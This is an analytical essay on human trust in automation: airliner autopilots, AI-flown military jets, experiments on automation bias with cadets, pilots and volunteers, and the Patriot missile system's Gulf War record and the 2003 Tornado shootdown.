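Unlike Auto GCAS, which acts for a few seconds in an emergency, airliner automation does much of the routine flying. Airline pilots have long complained that it surprises them and that their manual skills fade. In 1998, Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation published a survey of pilots of highly automated airliners. Most said the automation still did things that surprised them, and a large minority thought their manual flying had got worse.

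Many such surprises are mode errors, in which the pilot believes the autopilot is set to do one thing when it is set to do another. A pilot can trust the autopilot the right amount in general and still be wrong about what it is doing at that moment.

In 2013 a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration compared complaints of this kind with accident investigations, incident reports and observations of routine flights. It found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to step in, that they still confused autopilot modes, and that some had gaps in the knowledge and skill they needed to fly by hand. It also found that pilots regularly dealt with malfunctions and other risks before they led to harm.

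The accident data therefore support pilots' complaints about the kinds of failure that occur, but the complaints don't show how often those failures end badly. If the autopilot surprises a pilot who corrects it a moment later, the event will count in a survey but never appear in an accident report. Pilots' opinions of their own flying also can't replace a test of it, because those who rarely fly by hand have few chances to discover how much skill they have lost.

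In a more recent study of people at the start of their flying careers, Bender (2025) interviewed four instrument-flying instructors and seven trainees recruited through a university in the south-eastern United States. The instructors knew the risk of relying too much on automation and stressed manual flying when teaching instrument flying. The interviews show that some instructors take the problem seriously, but a sample of 11 volunteers cannot show how common over-reliance is among airline crews.

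### Airbus and Boeing

The two main makers of large airliners have given pilots different reasons to believe they are in control. Kahn and colleagues explain that Airbus sets "hard" limits, so the computers will not let the aircraft enter a state that could damage it or make it uncontrollable, whatever the pilot does with the controls. Boeing sets "soft" limits, which warn pilots who are approaching the same danger but let them continue. Airbus pilots learn to count on the computers to prevent certain mistakes, while Boeing pilots learn that they can override the limits by pulling firmly enough.

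Boeing's controls also let pilots feel or glimpse some changes that Airbus pilots have to read from a display. In most Boeing airliners, the two pilots' control columns move together, and the thrust levers move when the automation changes engine power. In modern Airbus airliners, the two pilots' sidesticks move independently, and the thrust levers stay still when the automation changes the power.

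Both approaches have very good safety records, and both have failed when the aircraft stopped behaving as its pilots had learned to expect. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, and the autopilot switched off. The bad readings also disabled the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, despite repeated stall warnings.

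Kahn and colleagues blame a mixture of human error and poor design, including a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand. The stall warning was especially misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell very low, because the computers treated the readings as invalid, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct response seem wrong. Critics also argued that Airbus's protections had left pilots too dependent on automation and short of practice. That may have contributed, but a skilled pilot could also have misread those signals.

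Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to keep the aircraft stable and help prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, as Boeing usually allows, but the company had not explained the change to them well. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots on those flights, and on a third that narrowly escaped disaster, had not responded to the software's unintended activation as Boeing had assumed they would.

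Many MAX pilots knew little or nothing about MCAS, so it would be misleading to blame the crashes on pilots trusting it too much. Boeing's safety analysis relied on a mistaken belief about pilots. Simulator experiments in which pilots followed false alerts come closer to testing overtrust.

### Trust in aircraft flown by AI

In July 2026 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, were testing F-16s with equipment that lets AI fly them while a human supervises (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). There is much less evidence about pilots' trust in such aircraft than about their trust in Auto GCAS.

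The nearest evidence from real flights comes from Wang et al. (2025), who reviewed more than 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023 on an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that trust changes with conditions, as does the level of trust people need before they let the aircraft carry on. However, they studied ordinary autonomous flight rather than combat, and interpreted the records using existing theories of trust.

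In research described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' mental workload, and pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. A bad experience with one drone did not reduce their trust in similar ones. This suggests that the pilots judged each drone separately, which is encouraging for calibration, although the researcher Joseph Lyons told PsyPost that the result needs replication. Judging each drone separately could also be a weakness, because if all the drones run the same software, a fault in one is a good reason to doubt the others.

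Officials have been more confident than this research warrants. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in an AI-flown F-16 in May 2024 and told the Associated Press that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He had only about an hour's direct experience of the aircraft, and he ran the service paying for the work. Lockheed Martin's programme manager has described Auto GCAS as the leading edge of autonomy in crewed aircraft, which encourages people to extend its good reputation to systems that do much more.

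Auto GCAS earned that reputation on one narrow task, where the danger is easy to define and video can show that the jet avoided the ground. An AI pilot has to make many decisions during a flight, and it may win a mock dogfight with tactics that would be reckless in a real one. Routine flying can also go wrong. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet built to accompany fighters, crashed shortly after take-off in California. The Air Force and General Atomics, which makes the jet, traced the crash to an autopilot error in calculating the aircraft's weight and balance.

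## What operators do when the advice is wrong

An operator who disagrees with a machine has to judge which of them is more likely to be wrong. Knowing how an ideal operator would make this judgment helps us interpret experiments on bad advice.

### When following is the better bet

Take a choice between two answers, such as friend or enemy. The advisor is right with probability r, the operator working alone is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways. Either the advisor is right and the operator wrong, with probability r(1 − h), or the operator is right and the advisor wrong, with probability h(1 − r). When they disagree, the chance that the advisor is right is therefore:

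r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

If the advisor is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator 70 per cent, they will disagree in 34 cases out of 100. The advisor will be right in 27 of those 34 cases, or 79 per cent, so the operator should follow the advice. If the advisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the operator 80 per cent, they will disagree in 44 cases out of 100. The advisor will be right in only 12 of those 44 cases, or 27 per cent, so the operator should keep the original answer.

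The formula always favours whichever of the two is more accurate, even if their errors are related, for instance because both rely on the same faulty radar picture. Cases where both are right add equally to r and h, so any gap between r and h comes from cases where the two disagree. Related errors change only how often the two disagree and how strongly the odds favour the more accurate one.

The 0.79 figure averages over both kinds of disagreement, so it can be badly misleading when threats are rare. Suppose again that ten aircraft in a thousand are hostile, and that the advisor is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator 70 per cent, whether an aircraft is hostile or harmless. In about 72 cases, the advisor will label an aircraft hostile when the operator thinks it is harmless, and fewer than three of those aircraft will be hostile. When the advisor labels an aircraft harmless and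 the operator thinks it is hostile, the advisor will almost always be right. This operator should therefore usually accept the advisor's "harmless" labels and doubt its "hostile" ones.

The right decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a hostile one pass, the operator should fire only when the aircraft is more than 90 per cent likely to be hostile. An operator can therefore believe that the advisor is probably right and still be correct to hold fire.

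The table lists the four possible outcomes, with the labels Kahn and colleagues use in *What is Human in Judgment?*, their experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator follows it | Correct use | Automation bias (a commission error) |
| The operator rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Even an ideal operator working with the advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time would give up a right answer seven times in 100, and each time would count as automation bias. An operator who never followed the advice would avoid those seven errors but make 27 others.

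### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take part in the experiment, and 236 completed it. They received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022, as part of a nine-country survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

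Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten scored rounds that followed, they had either ten or seven seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. The last five rounds were harder, with one of the three features completely hidden.

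After giving a first answer, participants received an identification from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this advisor either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time, however the advisor was described. In a control condition, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

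To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
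| Average accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ because they are shares of different totals. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice. Dividing the same 20 and 143 errors by half the rounds gives 7.8 and 18.0 per cent, close to the regression estimates. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, knowledge and experience of AI, and attitudes to it. After adjustment, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were about 40 per cent of a civilian's.

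The figures for rejecting right advice are much less useful, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but their totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and 44 per cent of rounds had AI advice, which makes about 519 easier rounds with advice. The paper reports 516, which is nearly all of them.

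That would inflate the count of rejections. The AI gave right advice in roughly 258 of the cadets' rounds. Even if the cadets had been guessing, this advice would have differed from their answers in only about 129 of those rounds, yet the paper records 229 rejections. At least 100 of these were therefore probably rounds in which a cadet gave the right answer, received advice that agreed with it, and kept it. Any group that seldom changes its answers will score a little under 50 per cent on this measure, so the similar results for cadets and civilians are almost no evidence of whether either group was averse to algorithms.

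Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

### Two sets of switching rates

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often people changed their answers. The rate is 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in its summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

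The figures in the tables are more likely to be the plain switching rate. They cover eight-ninths of all rounds, as expected if the control condition is excluded, and Horowitz and Kahn also report 23 per cent for the full nine-country sample. The figures in the text are about half as large, which suggests that they include only some of the switches or use a different denominator. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates.

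### Whether the cadets were better calibrated

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better-calibrated trust in AI than the civilians. The cadets gave up right answers less often when the AI was wrong, even though they probably started with the right answer more often and so had more chances to make this mistake. If practice accuracy carried over to the scored rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three. These estimates are rough because the scored rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft.

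The civilians could barely do the task. They were right 52 per cent of the time in practice with unlimited time, and guessing between the two answers would have given 50 per cent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow any advisor that is better than chance. When the advice was right half the time, the formula gives a 48 per cent chance that the AI was right in a disagreement with the average civilian, and a 23 per cent chance with the average cadet. Switching to the AI's answer therefore reduced accuracy very little for the average civilian but much more for the average cadet. Two groups with the same reasonable beliefs about the AI would still have behaved differently.

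The gap between cadets and civilians remains after the regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a crude test of skill. A cadet who identifies 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in the long run will get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. The adjustment therefore removes only part of the effect of skill.

People's responses to the description of the advisor give better evidence of calibration. According to the rates in the text, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the advisor had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. It is sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system, but the cadets knew about the testing only from the instructions, much as officers in Lushenko's surveys knew an imaginary weapon's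 precision only from its description. The cadets received no feedback in the scored rounds, so they could not discover that the "tested" advisor was no better than the other.

The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets answered three years later, after chatbots had come into wide use, and all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the civilians, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may explain the result, but say they cannot prove it. Comparing cadets who had received the teaching with cadets who had not would be a much better test.

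The results also don't show how cadets would behave as operators, because nobody's life depended on their answers and they worked on ten isolated pictures rather than monitoring a system for hours. The results suggest that cadets who were good at a short identification task were hard to talk out of right answers. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they knew when to trust the AI.

### What the cadets thought of AI

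The trust scores of 0.61 and 0.59 come from participants' responses to seven statements about AI after the ten rounds. In the regression, people with higher scores showed no sign of following wrong advice more often. Trust in AI could still be related to errors, because the similar averages hide large differences on particular statements. The table gives net agreement, the percentage of people who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

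| Statement about AI | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

Only the accuracy statement concerns how well AI performs, and the cadets were far more sceptical on that point. The other statements concern whether AI is useful, exciting or threatening. Averaging them all may have hidden the belief most likely to affect whether people accept an identification. Kahn and colleagues don't report whether the accuracy statement predicted errors by itself.

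### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn designed the task to test whether people rely on AI most when they know a little about it. They expected people with no knowledge of AI to be wary of it, beginners to overestimate both AI and their own understanding of it, and people with more experience to know its limits and rely on it about the right amount. Psychologists call overconfidence among people who know little about a subject the Dunning–Kruger effect.

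The survey covered about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each participant received a score for AI background, based on how much they had heard about AI, their experience with programming and AI applications, and their answers to two quiz questions. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both questions right.

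The predicted chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest background scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those at the top. Each of the three parts of the score followed a similar pattern. The rise was sharpest for familiarity, where the chance went from 19 to 29 per cent before falling to 22.

This fits the theory, but the curve measures switching rather than error. Changing a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as changing a right answer to a wrong one. Practice accuracy averaged 53 per cent across the nine countries, so most participants had little reason to prefer their own answers. It is not obvious that 25 per cent is too much reliance and 16 per cent is the right amount. The fall at the top of the scale also depends on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants scored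 below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an analysis that comes closer to measuring good judgement. They calculated how often changed answers were improvements among participants who had done badly in practice. The share rose from around 50 per cent among those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. If that holds up, people who know more about AI may be better at telling good advice from bad, although they may just look at aircraft more carefully.

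The cadets' average background score was 0.41, beyond the peak of the curve, so under Horowitz and Kahn's theory they should switch less than the young civilians, who averaged 0.25. Yet the West Point regression showed no link between AI background and following wrong advice. That doesn't refute the theory, because the regression tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

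Skill had a clearer effect than stated trust. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Under the ideal rule, less skilled participants would also change their answers more often. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with more positive attitudes to AI rely on it more, but in the regressions that also account for AI background, people with more positive attitudes changed their answers slightly less often, and the link was mostly weak.

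### Random advice about whether to kill

People deferred to the advice much more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants took the role of a drone operator and saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own identification, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

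The robot agreed with the participant in half of the 12 trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. Participants didn't know that it wasn't analysing the photographs, although it told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

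| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 American adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answers, so accuracy across all trials fell by only about half as much as the table suggests. They would still have done better to ignore the robot. When a person who is right 72 per cent of the time disagrees with advice that is right half the time, the advice is correct in only 28 per cent of cases.

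It is harder to say whether they should have known this. Two independent judges who both do better than chance will agree more often than not, so a robot that disagrees half the time suggests that either it or the participant is guessing. But participants got no feedback, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent, so many could reasonably have suspected that they were the ones guessing. Twelve trials are also too few to be sure, because even an advisor that was right 90 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing with such a participant on six or more of them.

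Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, and in one sense it clearly was, because participants greatly overestimated the robot's ability. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, though nothing they had seen justified that gap. However, the experiment deliberately made them unsure of what they remembered, and the photograph reappeared without a symbol, so they could not check their memory, unlike an operator who can look again at a radar track.

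Participants showed some judgement. They were less likely to change a right answer than a wrong one, and those who kept their answers had been about 66 per cent confident, compared with about 50 per cent for those who changed. They also switched from "civilian" to "enemy" less readily than from "enemy" to "civilian". This makes sense if they thought killing civilians was the worse mistake, although the instructions warned that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths.

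The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about as often to a projected image as to a life-sized humanoid in the room. In the online experiment, people changed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time when the machine gave its identifications in a text box and 67.9 per cent of the time when it was an animated humanoid. Removing a system's human features would therefore do little to stop people from deferring to it.

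Part of the gap between these results and those of the aircraft experiments arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. If random advice contradicted participants in half of the aircraft rounds, the switching rates in the West Point tables imply that cadets changed their answers in roughly 28 per cent of disagreements and civilians in roughly 46 per cent. The remaining gap may come from the harder memory task, the robot's manner or the different participants. None of the participants in the drone experiments were recruited as soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

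People may also accept a machine's facts while rejecting its advice on what to do. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military ethical decisions, compared a robot's advice with a human's. One participant called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice, and another did not "trust the morals of a computer". No participant reported following the robot's advice blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives, but someone the robot had persuaded might give the same reasons.

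### Errors when no alert comes

Operators can also make omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't alert them to it. The West Point experiment couldn't test for these errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Skitka tested for them in the student flight simulations by comparing 40 students who had a computer aid with 40 who had only their instruments.

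The aid failed to announce six events that the instruments showed clearly. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid had evidently made students watch their instruments less closely. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with about 84, because it helped them with the events it did announce.

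Students who thought this particular aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for monitoring also made more errors. Students who gave higher estimates of how often its instructions were wrong made fewer errors. Skitka's report reverses this last result, saying that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Students were asked how often the aid failed, so the negative correlation means that the more sceptical students did better.

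The students gave these estimates afterwards, so the cause could run in either direction. Sceptical students may have checked the instruments more, or students who checked more may have caught more of the aid's mistakes and rated it lower as a result. Holbrook and colleagues similarly found that participants who rated the robot as more capable changed their answers more often. In both studies, people rated the system they had just used, while the West Point questions were about AI in general. Questions about a specific system may therefore predict reliance better, although they did not in the experiment with Army aviators.

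### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake as students and online volunteers, who have little experience to draw on. In a 1998 study, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the flights, which ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the crew-alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine.

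Before the flights, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire after the flights, the pilots stated that the alert by itself was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Because they answered afterward, their answers don't show what they believed when they shut down the engine.

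Shutting down an engine because of one alert can be reasonable even when a fire is fairly unlikely, since a needless shutdown may do far less harm than a fire left to burn. That reasoning is hard to apply here, because the pilots themselves judged that keeping the engine running would have been safer. They also had other indicators to check, and checking is often better than obeying or ignoring an alert.

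The pilots may have thought they had checked the fire warning against other instruments. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. If this happened with the fire warning, a pilot could sincerely believe that alerts need confirmation and that he had seen that confirmation. Asking pilots whether they trust alerts too much, or asking them afterwards whether they had looked at other instruments, would not reveal the problem. Recordings of where they looked and what they did would be much better evidence.

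The study also tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would make them more careful. It had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern in a later analysis rather than by experiment, so it may be that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

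Aviation Today also mentions a separate experiment in which 75 per cent of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using paper checklists. A paper checklist requires the crew to look at the instruments before completing each item. Crews with automatic sensing don't have to do this, so they have less chance to notice that the instruments and the alert disagree.

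## Patriot: how belief in the automatic mode formed and what it led to

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the firing logic of its automatic mode was a version of the one in Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once a human gave permission, the computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable because people would have been too slow and a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles share the sky and are easier to confuse.

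In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the system before it. Automatic mode was a much bigger change. Operators could stop an engagement but had few other ways to influence how the computer handled it.

The Army's official trust in Patriot's automatic mode was low at first, for good reasons. Hawley worked on Army studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until units received it in the early 1980s. The studies suggested that the mode's logic was too brittle for use against aircraft. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of fighting, but the Army told units in its first guidance not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

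From 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot for a new role, shooting down short-range ballistic missiles. The modified Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991 flew at about two kilometres a second, so they could cover 60 kilometres, roughly the range of a Patriot missile, in about 30 seconds. An operator can't direct every step of an engagement that short. When Iraq began firing Scuds at Saudi Arabia and Israel, crews switched to automatic mode.

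### What Patriot hit in 1991

American leaders described Patriot's results in the Gulf War as nearly perfect. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, General Norman Schwarzkopf once put the record at 33 Scuds out of 33, and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) recounts how the Army's figures fell steadily after the war. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then checked the Army's evidence in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and his colleague George Lewis examined television footage of the engagements.

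| Date | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | Army | 96% success |
| May 1991 | Army | 69% success |
| April 1992 | Army | 59% success, with high confidence that 25% of warheads were destroyed |
| September 1992 | GAO | strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, weaker evidence in another 16% |
| 1993 onwards | Postol and Lewis | 28 failures in 29 filmed engagements, and no clear case of a destroyed warhead |

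The Army's 59 per cent success rate combines 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia, where Patriot units engaged about 28 Scuds, and 40 per cent in Israel, where they engaged about 16. Together, that makes 26 successes out of 44. GAO's 9 per cent is about four Scuds.

The disagreement was partly about what counted as success. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) explains that the Army counted an "intercept" when a Patriot came within lethal range of a Scud and exploded, even if the warhead survived. The Army's later assessments also counted warheads that Patriot had pushed off course. In *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress, Davis (1992) objected that the Army's records could not support its figures under its own definition. Some Patriot operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles. A laboratory report assumed that Patriot destroyed a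 warhead unless someone found damage on the ground, although some units never looked. The report relied on one engineer, who spent a total of 24 days visiting Saudi sites and always arrived days or weeks after the impact.

Postol's method was simple. A Patriot warhead throws out metal pellets, which are unlikely to hit anything more than five or ten metres away, and the footage seemed to show most Patriots exploding hundreds of metres from their targets. In Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, he reported about 25 clear misses and one hit, possibly on a piece of fuel tank. He then tested the Army's earlier claim of 80 per cent success in Saudi Arabia. Units fired about three Patriots at each Scud. If each missile hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one hits is:

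1 − (1 − p)³

For this to equal 0.8, p must be about 0.42. Postol calculated that the odds against seeing one hit and 25 misses at that rate were more than 60,000 to one. The calculation assumes that the cameras caught a representative sample of the attempts.

Experts told GAO that television footage couldn't establish whether a Patriot had hit its target. *Postol's Video Analysis* (GAO, 1992) reports their objections that the cameras took only 30 frames a second and that the two missiles could shift by up to 70 metres relative to each other between images. GAO did not do a technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists that began its work for the American Physical Society, examined the method and found most of the objections weak. Although a slow camera can't distinguish a hit from a near miss, it can show a miss of several hundred metres.

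No one can give an exact success rate, because the videos do not establish one and Patriot units did not routinely record their engagements, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions. But even if every engagement in the videos that Postol and Lewis did not score as a failure had been a success, the rate would be only about 40 per cent, well below the Army's figure of 59 per cent. The true rate was probably much lower. Postol did not think this would have been shameful, and said that before the war he might have considered 10 per cent a pretty good performance.

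The crews had little chance of discovering any of this. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* explains that Patriot could not detect whether it had hit its target. The computer displayed a "probable kill" when a missile detonated near the target's calculated position. It would record a kill even if the fuse detonated at up to six times the distance at which the warhead was likely to work. The committee also found that units had fired at least 45 per cent of their 158 missiles at debris or false targets.

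Operators usually learn how far to trust a system by comparing its output with what happens. In 1991, Patriot crews saw successful intercepts on their screens and flashes in the sky, but the Scud's warhead often fell where nobody from the unit would see it land. Crews who came home convinced that Patriot worked had reached a sensible conclusion, but the feedback they based it on was unreliable.

### From apparent success to trust without question

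The public dispute was almost entirely about Patriot's ability to destroy Scuds. The shootdowns of 2003 depended on a separate ability, telling a Scud from a friendly jet. A perfect record against Scuds would not have shown that Patriot could recognise a Tornado, though it might easily have made people feel that it could.

Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports from 1991 of Patriot units in automatic mode having close calls with friendly aircraft because of errors in classifying or identifying tracks. No unit shot down a friendly aircraft, and the Army seems to have given more weight to that outcome than to the warnings.

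The clearest Patriot failure of the war occurred at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where a software fault made one battery's tracking less accurate the longer its computer ran. The crew could not have foreseen the failure, because the system looked the same to them as it became less reliable. After more than 100 hours, the battery was searching the wrong part of the sky for a Scud, which destroyed a barracks. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Army officials had received Israeli data two weeks earlier that showed some loss of accuracy.

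Hawley thinks that self-congratulation after 1991 led to complacency, and complacency to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the fullest account. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach training courses or crew procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

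Meanwhile, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews. Its personnel practices often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, both in the van that controls a battery's fire and at the battalion headquarters above it. Courses concentrated on drills, and a crew could pass by carrying out a fixed sequence correctly, without having to decide whether a radar track made sense. An Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

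Hawley describes the resulting culture as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The RAF's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss also wrote that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that operators had been trained to trust the software. These sources agree on what the Army taught, but they are not fully independent, because the British and American investigators shared information and Hawley drew on the Army's reports.

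The public accounts are less informative about what individual operators believed, because they include no measurements of crews' trust from before the war. A soldier can learn in a classroom to trust a system and still privately doubt it. The Army did ask operators for their opinions during tests, but Hawley says these questionnaires were not enough, because operators new to a system "don't know what they don't know". Hawley also criticizes his own profession. For 20 years, the specialists who assessed Patriot for the Army concentrated on matters such as displays and controls, and their reports never discussed whether operators could supervise the automation effectively.

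In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence and urged the Army to be careful with automatic mode, but without success. After the shootdowns, an officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. The 1992 version was never published, so outsiders can't check how specific it was. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a later version, is mostly a general guide to how people supervise automated systems. Hawley says that his field can predict the kinds of error that will occur but not when or how often, and the same limits applied to his warning to the Army.

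### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In 2003, Patriot was used in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile aimed at its radar. The fullest public account of what followed is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board's findings.

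The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, shortly before three in the morning local time. It was following the published speed and height for the return. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the criteria Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles. The programmers had based these criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them very broad. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

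A reply from the Tornado's IFF transponder would have prevented the mistake. The battery sent an encrypted query, known as Mode 4, but received no reply. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that did not always trigger a cockpit warning. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for an aircraft without working IFF.

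All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have replied even if the battery had loaded the right codes.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the air traffic around them. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

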